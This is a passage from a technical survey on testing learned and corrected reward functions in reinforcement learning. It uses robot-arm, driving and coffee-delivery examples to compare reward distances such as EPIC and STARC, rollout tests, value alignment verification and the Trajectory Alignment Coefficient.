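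Longer training can have the same effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. The policies did as well as before or better in simulations of motorway traffic and pandemic lockdowns, but eventually got worse in a simulation of insulin dosing.

### Small average error, large regret

A reward can have a small average error and still lead to bad behaviour. In a small example, a robot puts a cup in one of 1,000 places. The intended reward is 1 for the half that are safe and 0 for the half that are unsafe. The corrected reward is right in 999 places but gives 2 in one unsafe place. Its average error is 0.002 when all places are weighted equally. Its EPIC distance from the intended reward is 0.063, slightly less than that of the preference reward that trained good policies in PointMaze. Yet a robot that optimises the corrected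 reward puts every cup in that one unsafe place and earns 0 under the intended reward.

If the error is at a safe place instead, the corrected reward gives −1 there rather than 1 and is right everywhere else. The regret is then zero, because the robot has 499 other safe places to choose from. But the average error is still 0.002 and the EPIC distance is still 0.063, so neither measure distinguishes this harmless error from the ruinous one.

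Lowering the average doesn't solve this. Suppose the coverage gives the overpaid place a probability $q$. The average error is $2q$ and the EPIC distance is about $2\sqrt{q}$, so both shrink as $q$ does, while the regret stays at 1. The coverage constant $K$ from the EPIC bound explains why. If neither policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as the coverage does, and $\varepsilon$ is the average error, then

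$$J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \le \frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops out because the robot makes only one placement. The robot always chooses a place with probability $q$, so $K$ is at least $1/q$. The bound is therefore at least $2 \times (1/q) \times 2q = 4$, however small $q$ is. A low average error limits the regret only if $K$ is also limited.

One way to close the gap is to limit the largest error instead of the average. If the corrected reward is within 0.05 of the intended one in every place, the robot can't lose more than 0.1, but confirming this requires checking all 1,000 places.

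Another option is to restrict the policy. If the robot may use each place at most ten times as often as the even coverage does, it can put only 1 per cent of its cups in the over-rewarded place, and the regret falls to 0.01. In practice, researchers usually penalise a policy for straying from familiar behaviour, with mixed results. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) added such a penalty in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found that performance got even worse, because the policy could also exploit the network that computed the penalty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their reference policies weren't good enough for this approach to work well. A reward that passes with a restriction in place is also safe only as long as that restriction stays in force.

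The third option is to include the relevant policies in the coverage. Take half the transitions from a trusted policy $\pi_0$ and half from the newly trained one, and give later transitions less weight, as the return does. If the new policy earns at least as much as the trusted one under the corrected reward, then

$$J_R(\pi_0) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound doesn't include the constant $K$, and neither policy has to be optimal. In the cup example, the average error on this coverage is 1, which is too large to overlook. The bound applies to one trained policy in one environment, and the two rewards must have the same scale and shaping. It also requires intended reward values for the transitions, and outside a benchmark, people have to provide them.

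### Learning the wrong cause

Mirage is artificial, but ordinary reward learning produces similar faults. Tien and colleagues studied them in three simulated robot tasks: Reacher, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave them 324 runs of varying quality. They used the true reward to label the better run in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They then fitted a reward to these comparisons and trained policies on both the learned reward and the true reward, using a million steps and three seeds for each.

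The learned rewards agreed with more than 92 per cent of the comparisons in a separate test set, but the policies were still poor.

| Task | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Itch scratching | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

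In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so poor training can't be the explanation. With the same number of comparisons on a fourth robot, HalfCheetah, the learned reward was higher for the good policy (816) than for the bad one (191), which points to poor training.

In nearly all the feeding runs, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, where a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth goes with a smaller distance. The learned reward rose as the signed difference fell, and the difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In Reacher, fast movement happened to go with slightly higher reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

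More data of the same kind did little for two of the tasks. When the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate went from 4 to 10 per cent in Reacher and from 0 to 1 per cent in itch scratching, although it went from 6 to 60 per cent in feeding. Extra runs from the same policies repeat the same correlations, so they may never separate the cause from whatever accompanies it.

Tien and colleagues also measured EPIC distances on two sets of transitions. On the data used to learn the reward, a large network was closer to the true reward than a small one, at 0.210 against 0.233. On transitions from the trained policies, both distances rose and the large network was farther away, at 0.707 against 0.598. A distance of 0.707 means that the large network's reward was uncorrelated with the true reward on those transitions, yet a tester who reused the learning data would have accepted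 it.

Measuring distance on the trained policy's transitions doesn't always expose a fault this clearly. In another comparison, noise in the simulated preferences made the feeding policies much worse, but the noisy reward's distance from the true reward on its policy's transitions was only 0.164, compared with 0.130 for the reward learned without noise. On the learning data, the noisy reward was closer to the true reward than the noise-free one was. By contrast, a reward that couldn't observe the food was far from the true reward on both sets of transitions, at 0.684 and 0.699. Missing information damages a reward almost everywhere, so it can be detected even on the learning data.

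*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this kind of confusion with a problem in CoinRun, a video game. The coin was always on the right, so agents could confuse running right with getting the coin.

### Choosing the coverage

A tester can start by sampling transitions from a random policy, a trusted policy, and a mixture that switches between them within each run. Switching only between runs would miss states that one policy can reach only after the other has done part of the task. The tester should report a distance for each source as well as for the pool, because pooling dilutes a fault that only one source reveals. Collecting 32,768 transitions takes only 27 minutes on an arm that makes 20 steps a second, but random movements of a real arm can break things. A simulator avoids that danger and can be used if it is accurate enough. If only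 one transition in 100,000 shows the fault, however, there is a 72 per cent chance that a sample of this size will miss it.

Plotting the range of each input in the learning data is a useful first step before collecting anything else. The feeding task has 40 inputs, so this takes 40 plots, one of which would have shown that the spoon was seldom behind the head. The tester can then place the simulated spoon in front of the mouth, move it past the head and record the corrected reward as it moves. The reward should rise and then fall. To separate inputs that happen to vary together, the tester can also build states in which one changes without the other, such as a CoinRun level with the coin on the left. This takes little computing time but a lot of human time, because 40 inputs make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and somebody has to judge which ones matter.

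### Adding the new policy's transitions

The next step is to train a new policy on the corrected reward, add its transitions to the coverage and measure again. Transitions from all of training are useful, not just those from the finished policy, because the reward also has to guide the policy early on, when it still performs badly. The training run already produces these transitions, but a reward distance was meant to avoid the need for that run. The new transitions should also be pooled with the earlier ones, because a finished policy may barely move, and on such narrow coverage the Pearson correlation magnifies tiny errors.

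Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar idea in their repair loop, where people compare each new policy's runs with those of a reference policy. In their traffic task, a reward for average speed led automated cars to block a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway. People can compare this behaviour with runs of a reference policy based on human driving. Over four tasks, with simulated preferences and three seeds, their method matched or beat every alternative by the end, even when the reference policy was random.

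Each round covers only the places that the latest reward made attractive to the policy. Suppose a reward is wrongly high in 20 separate places, and each correction fixes only the one with the highest reward. The tester would need 20 training runs to find them all, plus another to confirm that none remained within reach. A correction that generalises would fix several at once, but testers can't rely on that.

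Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues justify stopping when two successive rounds produce the same policy by proving that this policy does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that policies are optimal, that preferences are error-free over every pair of runs the two policies can produce, and that people judge runs by how far their actions fall short of optimal ones. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

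### Searching for disagreement

A tester can also look for transitions on which two candidate rewards disagree. The candidates might be the rewards before and after the correction, or two rewards fitted to the same feedback with different random seeds. The tester first removes shaping and differences of scale, which would otherwise dominate the comparison, and then sorts the stored transitions by the size of the disagreement. These steps take minutes. Someone then reviews the 50 transitions with the largest disagreements and decides which candidate, if either, is right.

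Sorting can't find faults outside the stored transitions. To search beyond them, the tester can train one policy on the difference $\hat R_1 - \hat R_2$ and another on $\hat R_2 - \hat R_1$, which takes two more training runs. Training pushes each policy toward transitions that one reward rates higher than the other does, and everything the policies find is reachable. Searching directly over network inputs is quicker, but it tends to produce impossible states that waste the judge's time.

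Comparing rewards won't reveal a fault they share. Two networks fitted to the same feeding runs may both give a higher reward when the spoon is behind the head, because nothing in those runs contradicted this. The search works better for arbitrary errors, which differ from one network to the next. These differences also explain why averaging five networks helped McKinney and colleagues, since the other four dilute a spuriously high value from one network.

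In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, choosing comparisons by disagreement worked less well than choosing them with a reference policy. One alternative they tested selects the pairs of runs on which its reward estimates are most uncertain, but it draws all the runs from the current policy. Even with their way of fitting the correction, it needed more preferences than their method in three of the four tasks. In theory, one could search all pairs of policies for the most informative comparison, but they describe this as intractable for complex rewards and did not test it.

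### Why some transitions always remain

No combination of these steps covers a large state space. Reacher's state has 11 dimensions, and the lockdown simulation's has 312. Dividing each of Reacher's dimensions into ten intervals gives 100 billion cells, which would take a person about 3,200 years to judge at one per second. A network that scored a million cells per second would finish in 28 hours, but it would only give the corrected reward for each cell, and someone would still have to say what the intended reward is. Testers therefore have to assume that a reward that is right at one point is also right nearby, but this assumption fails for Mirage.

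A tester can detect when the robot makes transitions unlike those in the learning data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the transitions in the learning data from those of the trained policy, using 50 runs of each, and used its outputs to estimate how far apart the two distributions were. For feeding, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward's inputs included information about the food and 45.7 when they didn't. The method needs no reference reward, but a high estimate doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because a good policy may also make unfamiliar transitions. A similar detector could run while the robot works and stop the arm when a transition looks unlike anything in the tests. Somebody could then judge that transition and add it to the coverage for the next check.

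## Checking a reward when the intended objective is not written down

Nearly all the distances reported so far compare a learned reward with a true reward supplied by a benchmark. The teacher in the kitchen has no such function. They can say which of two runs went better, but they can't score every transition the robot might make. The tester therefore has to use what people can supply, and a pass is weaker evidence than it would be against the true reward.

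### A proxy built from human labels

One substitute is a proxy, a reward $R_P$ that someone fits to a large set of human labels and then uses as the reference. The labelling is expensive, but it happens once, and the tester can compare every later correction with the same proxy. Gleave and colleagues suggest this for benchmarks. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, the proxy's own error simply adds to the measured distance:

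$$D(\hat R, R) \le D(\hat R, R_P) + D(R_P, R)$$

If the corrected reward is 0.10 from the proxy, and the proxy is within 0.15 of the intended reward, then the corrected reward is at most 0.25 from the intended one, which means a correlation of at least 0.875. We can also use the inequality to reject a correction, since a reward at 0.40 from this proxy must be at least 0.25 from the intended reward. But we can't use the proxy to rank two good corrections, because one that is 0.05 from it may be farther from the intended reward than one that is 0.12 from it.

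All three distances have to use the same sampling distributions. If the 0.15 comes from transitions without rugs, it gives no information about rewards on rugs.

The 0.15 is also hard to determine. Gleave and colleagues consider a true reward that can be queried a limited number of times, such as the output of a slow simulation. The tester could query it on fresh transitions and measure the proxy's error. Using people's scores instead would be much less accurate. Suppose two people score the same transitions, their errors are independent, and their scores correlate at 0.8. A perfect proxy would then correlate at only $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with either person's scores, which gives a distance of 0.23. Averaging the scores of 25 people would reduce the distance to 0.05, but it wouldn't remove mistakes that they all make. People may also give points for progress. This is a kind of shaping,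 and EPIC can remove it only if they also score jumps between unrelated states.

A test that takes less work is to split the labels in half, fit a proxy to each half and measure the distance between the proxies. If they are 0.30 apart, at least one is 0.15 or more from the intended reward. But both may be badly wrong in the same way even if they are only 0.02 apart, so the test gives only a lower bound on the error, and certifying a correction requires an upper bound.

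### Agreement among learned rewards

The tester can also work without a reference reward by comparing rewards that different methods learned from different data. This requires no new human feedback if people have already given feedback in more than one form. Gleave and colleagues propose clustering these rewards, and argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result. They add that someone could study one reward in a cluster closely with interpretability tools, and that the regret bound would then give some guarantee for the rewards near it.

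This works against errors that differ between rewards, but it can fail when the rewards share a bias. Suppose each of two learned rewards is the sum of the intended reward, a shared bias, and a private error. The intended reward and the bias each have a variance of 1, each private error has a variance of 0.1, and all of these are uncorrelated. The table compares this pair with a pair that has the same private errors but no bias.

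| Pair | Distance between the two | Distance of each from the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Shared bias | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The biased pair agree better than the unbiased pair. A tester who looked for the tightest cluster would choose the wrong one.

Using several fitting methods on the same labels catches some faults. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) learned how much a driver in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 should value progress along the track. They used 1,429 comparisons that always favoured the faster lap. The standard cross-entropy loss gave progress a weight of 0.5, and policies trained on that reward averaged 277.7 seconds a lap. The paper's own loss gave a weight of 7.0, and policies trained on that reward averaged 270.7 seconds. A tester who saw the large gap between the weights would have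 known that the fitting method mattered. But if the labels had contained a mistake, both methods would probably have learned it.

Agreement between learned rewards is better evidence when the rewards come from different people, different kinds of feedback and different environments. For example, a reward fitted to comparisons in one kitchen and another fitted to demonstrations elsewhere are unlikely to both wrongly favor the back left corner. Even then, agreement only shows that any remaining fault is common to all the sources.

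### A short test with a guarantee

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a small, fixed set of questions that could distinguish aligned robots from misaligned ones. They count a robot as aligned if every policy that is optimal for its reward is also optimal for the person's reward. They assume that the robot acts optimally for its own reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. The person's reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$ and the robot's is $R'(s) = w' \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$.

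Take a robot that holds a cup at the table and has three options, with these expected totals:

| Option | Deliveries | Steps | Broken cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Short cut | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person's weights are 10 for a delivery, −1 for a step and −8 for a broken cup, so the three options are worth 7, 5 and 0. Subtracting each inferior option's row from the best option's row gives the two test rows, (0, 2, −0.5) and (1, 3, 0). The robot passes if, for both rows, multiplying each entry by the robot's corresponding weight and adding the results gives a positive number. This means its penalty for a broken cup must be more than four times its penalty for a step, and its reward for a delivery must be more than three times its penalty for a step. A robot with weights (100, −1, −5) passes, although its weights differ widely from the person's.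 A robot with weights (10, −1, −3) fails, and it would take the short cut.

In a larger environment, the test needs a row for every state $s$, every optimal action $a$ and every inferior action $b$. Let $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ be the discounted feature totals that the robot can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows the person's optimal policy. Each row is $\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}$, and the rows form a matrix $\Delta$. The robot passes if

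$$\Delta w' > 0$$

that is, if every entry is positive. By the robot's own reward, the person's policy then beats every departure from it in a single step, and a policy that no such departure can improve is optimal. The inequality is strict because a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy a weaker version, and a robot with that reward might do anything.

Most rows are redundant, and a linear program can find and remove them. In a small grid with a goal, open ground and water, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions, which check that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering and prefers open ground to water. The tester can pose each question as a choice between two runs. A tester who has the corrected reward can more easily read off its weights or evaluate it at as many suitable states as there are features.

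Under these assumptions, a pass proves that the robot's best actions are right in every state of that environment. The condition doesn't check the order of the inferior actions, so the agent that learned A > C > B passes. A harmless robot can also fail. If the person considers two actions equally good, a robot that ranks only one of them as best is harmless, but it fails if it ranks the other below a bad action.

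Brown and colleagues tried their tests on random gridworlds, with 50 randomly drawn rewards for each. The tests that used the robot's weights or its preferences between runs made no errors. Tests that used only the robot's actions in selected states sometimes passed misaligned robots, though by design they never failed aligned ones. No finite number of observed actions can certify a policy that acts partly at random. A policy that chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time in some state has a 36 per cent chance of choosing correctly there 20 times in a row.

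The greater difficulty for the teacher is that the tester needs the person's weights to build $\Delta$. Brown and colleagues instead collect the person's preferences between pairs of runs and use each preference as a row of $\Delta$. In a driving simulator, with a program standing in for the person, they built tests from 10 to 100 such preferences. The best tests classified every reward correctly, one of them with six questions, and using more than 50 preferences helped little. After removing close calls, they counted a reward as aligned if it agreed with the program's reward on a pool of over 1,000 comparisons.

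In a pilot study that used the researchers' own preferences, accuracy at telling aligned rewards from misaligned ones peaked at 72 per cent. The researchers had tried to make about half the rewards aligned, so guessing would score around 50 per cent. To label each reward as aligned or not, they computed one good run for it and judged whether the run looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it leaves out states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches. The 72 per cent therefore measures agreement with a very short rollout test.

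The guarantee also depends on the tester's list of features. If the reward network responds to the back left corner and the list has no feature for corners, none of the questions can reveal this response. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can come from a deep network, and that newer methods let a robot notice when its features can't explain what a person does and ask for more.

They also prove that two specially built environments are enough to certify a reward for all environments with the same states. In each state, the robot chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the intended reward runs from 0 to 1 and gives some state 0.6. In one environment the gamble has a 55 per cent chance of reaching the best state, so the robot should stay. In the other the chance is 65 per cent, so the robot should gamble.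 If it does both, its own reward for that state, on the same scale, lies between 0.55 and 0.65. This result is of little use to the teacher, because the test requires the intended reward of every state and an environment in which any state can be made to lead to any other. With 1,000 states, the two environments also involve 1,996 separate choices.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

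Once the person's weights are unknown, what remains of the driving test is a set of runs that a person has compared. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns such a set into a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it for cases where an engineer writes the reward and somebody else knows what the task requires. The tester computes the return of each run under the reward and checks, pair by pair, whether the order matches the person's:

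$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward's ranking and the person's agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The paper's example has four possible outcomes for a self-driving car, one of which is a gamble:

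| Outcome | Return | Reward's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe arrival, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The reward and the person agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only about whether to stay parked or risk a crash, so the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise would disagree with the person on the same pair and also tie parking with crashing, for a score of 0.55.

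Raising the penalty for a crash to 91 makes the gamble worth slightly less than staying parked, and the score rises to 1. The reward still ranks a gamble with a 1 per cent risk of crashing above staying parked, because that gamble is worth about 9. Nobody asked the person whether they would accept that risk, so a perfect score shows only that the reward orders these particular outcomes correctly.

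The coefficient resembles the episode-return correlation that Gleave and colleagues tested, but it compares rankings instead of returns, and one of the rankings comes from a person instead of a second reward. Shaping can change both measures. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the two outcomes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Their proof assumes infinitely long runs. In a 200-step clip with a discount of 0.99, about 13 per cent of the final state's potential remains in the return, so heavy shaping can still reorder short clips.

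Ranking runs takes much less work than labelling data for a proxy. In a small grid task where an agent has to find food and water, scores from 12 runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200. The researchers used agents partly trained on different rewards so that the runs would differ visibly. If all the runs look alike, the score can't reveal faults in how the reward treats other behaviour.

Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of rewards for this task. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when a plot of the two rankings was added. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people use a good ranking but doesn't show whether they can produce one.

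The 2026 paper on the coefficient used the judgements of a real person, one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must land on a pad. Eleven other practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward. All of them could see the returns that their weights gave to a sample of the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the other five, with standard errors of about 20 percentage points each. One reward that always succeeded and four that always failed would also give 20 per cent, so the result depends on very few people.

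The participants who saw the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average. Anyone who tunes a reward this way should keep some comparisons back, because a perfect score on the comparisons used for tuning may mean little. If a person labelled 15 pairs by tossing a coin, there would typically be a 60 per cent chance that some choice of eight weights agreed with every label. Users of Muslimani and colleagues' newer method, which trains a reward to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, should also keep some comparisons back, because the score on comparisons used in training is not an independent check.

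### Why some researchers prefer it to trained policies

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, use the coefficient as their main measure instead of training policies. They explain that in their simulations of lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, any training takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal policy is intractable. They also argue that the coefficient covers how a reward ranks all the runs, while a trained policy shows only what the reward ranks highest. They say they want a reward that matches the intended one, whether or not it is good for training.

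Even a very detailed written description of the true reward may help little. When a language model wrote a reward function from such a description for one of two insulin-dosing objectives, the average score was 0.21. When a language model instead used the same description to judge pairs of imagined outcomes, and an algorithm fitted a reward to its judgements, the score was 0.84. For the other objective, the two methods scored 0.84 and 0.95, respectively.

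The argument about cost is sound, but the one about coverage is weaker. The coefficient covers all the runs in the sample, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew their 500 runs from a policy at various stages of training on the true reward, and such a sample may contain nothing like the behaviour that a faulty reward encourages. Even if the sample includes that behaviour, the score may barely change. Suppose a reward ranks the worst of 500 runs first and orders the other 499 perfectly. It gets 499 of 124,750 pairs wrong and scores 0.992, although training on it would push a policy towards the worst run. A trained policy shows only what a reward ranks highest, but that is the behaviour training will favour.

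These scores, like those in Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor's *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), also compare a learned reward with a known true one. Human rankings introduce ties. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots and let them choose how many grades to use, which ranged from 4 to 12. If someone sorts 100 runs evenly into four grades, a reward that orders the runs consistently with those grades, and has no ties of its own, scores only 0.87. With twelve grades, the same reward scores 0.96. A tester should therefore report how many agreements, disagreements and ties there were along with the score.

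### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The simplest use of human comparisons is to set some aside before fitting the reward and count how many it predicts correctly. Developers of language models usually test their reward models this way, with a person or another model choosing the better of two answers. If there are no ties, this accuracy contains the same information as the coefficient:

$$\sigma = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

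So 0.67 in the driving example corresponds to an accuracy of 83 per cent. The coefficient's advantage lies mainly in how it treats ties.

The robot tasks of Tien and colleagues show that a learned reward's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how a policy trained on it behaves. Their learned rewards agreed with more than 92 per cent of the test comparisons, equivalent to a coefficient of at least 0.84. Policies trained on these rewards succeeded in 10 per cent of runs for reaching, 60 per cent for feeding and 1 per cent for scratching an itch, while policies trained on the true reward succeeded in 83 to 99 per cent. The test comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training data, so a learned reward could agree with them by relying on the same false correlations.

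Accuracy can also mislead in a language model because optimisation selects for high scores. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one bad kind of answer, which makes up 1 per cent of what the language model writes, and ranks everything else perfectly. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs contain one such answer and one other, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 98 per cent. But if the system writes 100 answers and returns the one with the highest score, it returns a bad answer 63 per cent of the time. Training the language model on this reward would probably make such answers even more common.

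As with the coverage for a reward distance, it helps to include runs of both the newly trained policy and a trusted one in the test set. It is also better to hold back whole runs than individual pairs. If a tester pairs up Tien and colleagues' 324 runs and splits the pairs at random, nearly every run in the test set also appears in training. Holding back 64 runs would still give 2,016 pairs, though these provide less information than 2,016 pairs that share no runs.

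### When the judges are wrong

Even a perfect reward won't match people's choices 100 per cent of the time if people make mistakes. Suppose two equally good judges agree on 75 per cent of pairs and their errors are independent. Each is then right about 85 per cent of the time, so a perfect reward would match either judge at that rate. A reward that matched 95 per cent of a judge's choices would have to be predicting some of the judge's mistakes.

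Taking the majority vote of more judges helps only on pairs that each judge gets wrong less than half the time. If each of five judges independently errs on a pair 20 per cent of the time, their majority errs 6 per cent of the time. But if something about the pair misleads each of them 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the camera hides the edge of the shelf, the majority is wrong 68 per cent of the time. Muslimani and colleagues prove that noisy labels lead to the same best reward as clean ones in the limit where their loss function counts only the order of the returns. Their proof also requires the chance of a wrong label to be below one half for every pair.

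It can also be unclear whether a judge is wrong. Kharyal and colleagues found that people often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns under the environment's own reward. They see this as a sign that people care about things the environment's reward leaves out. Some of the variation may also come from inconsistent judging. The tester can estimate how much is random by showing the same person the same pair of runs twice, a few days apart, but a person who makes the same mistake both times will look consistent.

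Rollout tests depend on the same judges. If the judges notice only four in five failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent. If the robot grips the cups hard enough to leave hairline cracks that nobody can see on the video, apparently clean runs give no upper bound on how often this happens, however many there are.

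## A worked check of a robot's reward after a correction

An invented example, small enough to work through by hand, makes the two checks easier to compare. A robot carries coffee from a kitchen to a desk by one of three routes. The short route has length 1 and passes a laptop, the middle route has length 2, and the long route has length 3. The intended reward for a trip is minus the route's length, minus 3 if the robot passes the laptop, and minus another 3 if it passes close to a person.

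The robot first learned a reward equal to minus the route's length, so it always took the short route. Its owner then pushed the arm away from the laptop a few times, and the refitted reward includes the laptop penalty, of exactly the right size. Nobody else was in the room during these corrections, so the refitted reward still has no penalty for passing a person.

The room has three possible layouts. Layout A has no person in it, layout B has one on the middle route, and layout C has one on the long route.

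| Reward | Layout | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | A | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| Intended | B | −4 | −5 | −3 |
| Intended | C | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| First learned | Any | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Corrected | Any | −4 | −2 | −3 |

### The rollout test

Training is trivial here because the best policy takes whichever route has the highest reward. In layout A, the correction does what the owner wanted. The robot used to take the short route, the worst of the three, and now takes the middle route, the best.

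Before the correction, the robot also took the short route in layout B, for a regret of 1. The corrected reward sends it along the middle route, past the person, which is the worst choice available and raises the regret to 2. The laptop penalty is right, but it made the robot's behaviour in B worse because the robot now avoids the laptop by passing the person, a hazard the reward doesn't include.

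If 5 per cent of trips take place in layout B and the rest in A, the correction cuts the average regret from 1.95 to 0.10. Despite this large improvement, the corrected robot carries hot coffee past somebody on one trip in 20, which the owner may not want.

A tester who draws 20 layouts at random has a 36 per cent chance of missing B, and needs 59 layouts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Three trips are enough to find the fault if the tester thinks of people as a possible hazard and puts a person on each route in turn.

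### The distance

For the second check, we compute a STARC distance between each learned reward and the intended one. The calculation is short because the trip ends after a single decision. For each of the two rewards, we subtract each layout's mean over the three routes, then divide the result by its overall size. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two normalised rewards. The mean is the value of a policy that picks a route at random, so subtracting it is the VAL canonicalisation described earlier.

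In layout A, the intended reward becomes $(-1, 1, 0)$ and the first learned reward becomes $(1, 0, -1)$. Both have length $\sqrt2$, so the distance before the correction is

$$\frac12 \left\| \frac{(-1,1,0) - (1,0,-1)}{\sqrt2} \right\| = \frac12 \cdot \frac{\sqrt6}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.866$$

The corrected reward is identical to the intended one in layout A, so the distance falls to 0.

To include layout B, we weight the squared differences in each layout by how often it occurs. In B the intended reward becomes $(0,-1,1)$ while the corrected one is still $(-1,1,0)$, and the squared difference between them is 6. If B makes up a share $q$ of the trips and A the rest, the distance after the correction is

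$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{6q}{2}} = \sqrt{0.75\,q}$$

When A and B are equally common, the correction reduces the distance from 0.866 to 0.612. When B makes up 5 per cent of layouts, the corrected reward's distance is 0.194. A tester who estimates the distance from 20 random layouts gets exactly 0 if the sample contains no B, which again happens 36 per cent of the time. The STARC guarantees don't apply to that estimate, because the sample gives B zero weight, and a measure that gives some layouts no weight is not a norm on all the rewards.

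The results for each layout are more informative. The last column gives the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from Muslimani and colleagues, which measures how well the two rankings of the routes agree. The owner can supply one of those rankings without writing down any penalties, by answering three questions per layout about which of two routes is better.

| Layout | Regret, before and after | Distance, before and after | Ranking agreement, before and after |
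|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, then 0 | 0.866, then 0 | −0.33, then 1 |
| B | 1, then 2 | 0.866, then 0.866 | −0.33, then −0.33 |
| C | 2, then 0 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.33, then 0.33 |

In B and C the correction changed neither the distance nor the ranking agreement, although the robot's behaviour got worse in B and better in C. In B both rewards misrank two of the three pairs of routes, but not the same two. In C each reward misranks one pair. The first reward misranks the short and middle routes, which matters because the middle route is the best. The corrected reward misranks the short and long routes, but the robot takes neither.

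The distance of 0.5 in layout C is a false alarm only if the middle route stays open. While it is open, the robot chooses well. If a chair blocks it, the robot takes the long route past the person, for a reward of −6 instead of −4. With only two routes left, the canonical rewards are exact opposites and the distance is 1.

A pooled distance can also rank two corrections in the wrong order. Suppose a second correction has the right penalty for passing a person but a laptop penalty of 2.2 instead of 3. It leads the robot to the best route in both A and B. Yet when B makes up 5 per cent of trips, its pooled distance from the intended reward is 0.199, slightly more than the 0.194 of the original correction, which sends the robot past the person. Reporting each layout separately would reveal the danger in B, where the original correction's distance is 0.87 and the second's is 0.21. In A, the distances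 are 0 and 0.18.

### Corrections by pushing a robot

Real corrections are messier than the owner's few pushes. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had people correct a real robot arm by hand while it carried a cup, and came close to running both checks on the same learned rewards.

Their robot's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the height of the cup above the table. When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates the path $\xi_h$ that the person seems to want, and compares the feature totals $\Phi$ along it with those along its own planned path $\xi_r$. It then updates its weights and plans a new path:

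$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Pushing the robot away from a laptop lowers the path's total for the feature "near the laptop", so that feature's weight falls. The same push also makes the path longer, so the robot may also learn to reward long paths. To limit such unintended changes, the researchers tried a version that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

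In the first study, ten people corrected three faults, including carrying the cup over a laptop. The researchers chose the intended objective and showed each participant the desired path. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time than a robot that yielded to pushes and then went back to its plan. The relevant feature was also significantly closer to its value on the desired path. This rollout test is a lenient test of the reward, because participants could push the arm during the run and the robot was not tried on a new arrangement of the table.

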